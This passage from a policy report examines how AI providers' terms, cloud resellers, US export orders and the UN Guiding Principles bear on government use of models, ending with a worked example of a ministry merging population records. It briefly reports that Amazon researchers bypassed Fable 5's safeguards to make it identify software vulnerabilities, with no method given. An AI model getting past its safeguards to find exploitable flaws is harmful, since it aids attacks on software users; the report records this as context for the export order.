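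Companies also limit how much they monitor their own services. Google Cloud logs some customers' requests to detect abuse, and authorised employees may assess those its software flags. Google can suspend customers that fail to fix a problem. But it exempts customers that have a "Master Agreement" from this logging by default, and has separate rules for its most advanced models. Governments are among the customers most likely to negotiate their own agreements, so the default may exempt some of the customers whose misuse would do the most harm. Some government customers also have legitimate privacy concerns. A health ministry, for example, has good reason not to want an American company's staff reading patients' records.

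When a cloud company resells a model, two companies' terms may apply. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and a reseller's terms also bind its US government customers to that policy. Google Cloud forbids customers to let their own users break its rules. But the developer may never see customers' requests. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for AI models, that it does not pass their requests to the models' developers.

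OpenAI and Microsoft can disagree about whom to serve. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking direct access to its models from China. Microsoft said it was still offering the same models to Chinese customers through data centres outside China.

### When the supplier's government steps in

A state that relies on a foreign model also depends on the developer's government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

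The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

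A ministry abroad that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a matter it had no part in. This partly supports the fear behind Israel's reported Nimbus terms, although no contract clause can override an American export order. It also gives governments a reason to prefer open-weight models, since no developer or foreign government can switch off a copy on a ministry's own servers.

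In November 2026 the United States targeted a different gap in its export controls. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies using such arrangements to get round existing restrictions.

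Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out the details. From 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

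12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips across them. It also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese companies later, and data centres that already serve them must get a licence within 90 days. Unlike the 1982 rules on South Africa, it has no allowance for a small share of American parts, so even one controlled chip inside a foreign-made machine counts.

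Like the South African controls, the rule depends on what the seller knows. But it is based on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of what the company does, so it restricts a Chinese games company but not an allied country's secret police. It also removed an export-control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

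### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main international standard for companies facing these choices. The Harvard professor John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, which are not a treaty, every company should respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates, even where local law does not protect them.

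A company should first look for the harm that its business could do, ask the people at risk, act on what it finds and report publicly on the results. This process is called human rights due diligence. What the company should do about a harm depends on its part in it:

- If it causes the harm, it should stop and help put things right.
- If it contributes to a harm that someone else commits, it should end its contribution, help put things right and use its influence to reduce what remains.
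- If its product is linked to the harm only through a customer, it should use its influence over that customer, and consider leaving if this fails.

If a developer's engineers tune a model to pick out members of a minority for the police, the developer probably contributes to what the police do next. If the police instead misuse its general-purpose model, against its terms, the developer may only be linked to the harm, though it moves towards contributing if it learns of the misuse and carries on.

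Under the Principles, companies with too little influence should try to increase it, as Polaroid could have done with Frank and Hirsch. They should also consider whether leaving would hurt people, as Kodak's departure from South Africa hurt its staff there.

The Guiding Principles expect more of a seller than an acceptable-use policy does, because they call on the provider to look for possible harms before the sale. A policy makes the customer responsible for misuse and lets the provider act after a breach. The Principles' weakness is that each company judges its own part in a harm, and a company that wants to keep a customer can usually find a reason to say it is merely linked to the harm.

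### A ministry cleans its population register

Suppose the interior ministry of Norland, an invented country of 20 million people, wants to use a hosted model to clean its population register and merge it with its address and residence-permit records. The ministry also runs the police. The work has four steps, and the policies treat them differently. If the ministry instead ran an open-weight model from Meta or DeepSeek, that developer's terms would apply.

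1. **Correcting spellings and dates.** All six developers' terms allow this. OpenAI might require approval first if the police will search the finished register, because that could make it a law enforcement use.

2. **Deciding which entries describe the same person.** OpenAI forbids customers to "aggregate" private information without people's authorisation. Read literally, this would stop almost any national statistics office, so OpenAI may accept a statute as authorisation, but the wording does not settle it. Anthropic restricts merged profiles mainly when a customer passes them to third parties for a banned use. The ministry's own merger would probably be acceptable, unless its purpose was to follow people's movements. Google would have to decide whether regular updates of everyone's address amount to tracking.

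3. **Filling in a blank "ethnic group" column.** OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes fits this step best. Anthropic and Microsoft specifically ban such inferences from biometric data, and the model could work from surnames and birthplaces. South African officials likewise worked from existing records. Anthropic could still apply its ban on discriminatory practices, but it might first need to know what the ministry planned to do with the column. Meta's terms would allow the step if Norland's law did, and DeepSeek's would allow it anyway.

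4. **Listing people whose permits seem to have expired.** Anthropic requires a qualified person to review recommendations on immigration or citizenship status, and requires the customer to tell the people affected that it used AI. It exempts work in which the model only applies a fixed rule, which might cover a simple date check. If the list went to the police as suggestions for arrest, Anthropic would ban it. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in migration, and Google requires human supervision of harmful automated decisions in "high-risk domains", though migration is not among its examples.

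If 2 per cent of the entries were uncertain, clerks would have 400,000 cases to check. At three minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about a year for ten clerks. The ministry would be tempted to have them approve the model's answers without reading them, and a wrong match could give someone another person's expired permit.

Before signing, the provider could ask for the law behind the project, the list of columns and the names of the agencies that would have access. During the work it might see the "ethnic group" heading in the requests, if its privacy terms let it look. It could not see whether the clerks read each case or who searched the finished register. If the ministry hired a private contractor to send the records, the provider might not know that its customer was a government.

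Under the Guiding Principles, the provider should therefore decide what to refuse and what conditions to set before the merger, while the ministry still needs its help. It could refuse the third step, require the ministry to keep logs for an independent auditor, or insist that the police have no access. Closing the account after the merger would stop new updates from the model, but the ministry would keep the clean copy. The ministry could also do without the provider, because an open-weight model on its own servers would probably be good enough to match names and addresses.
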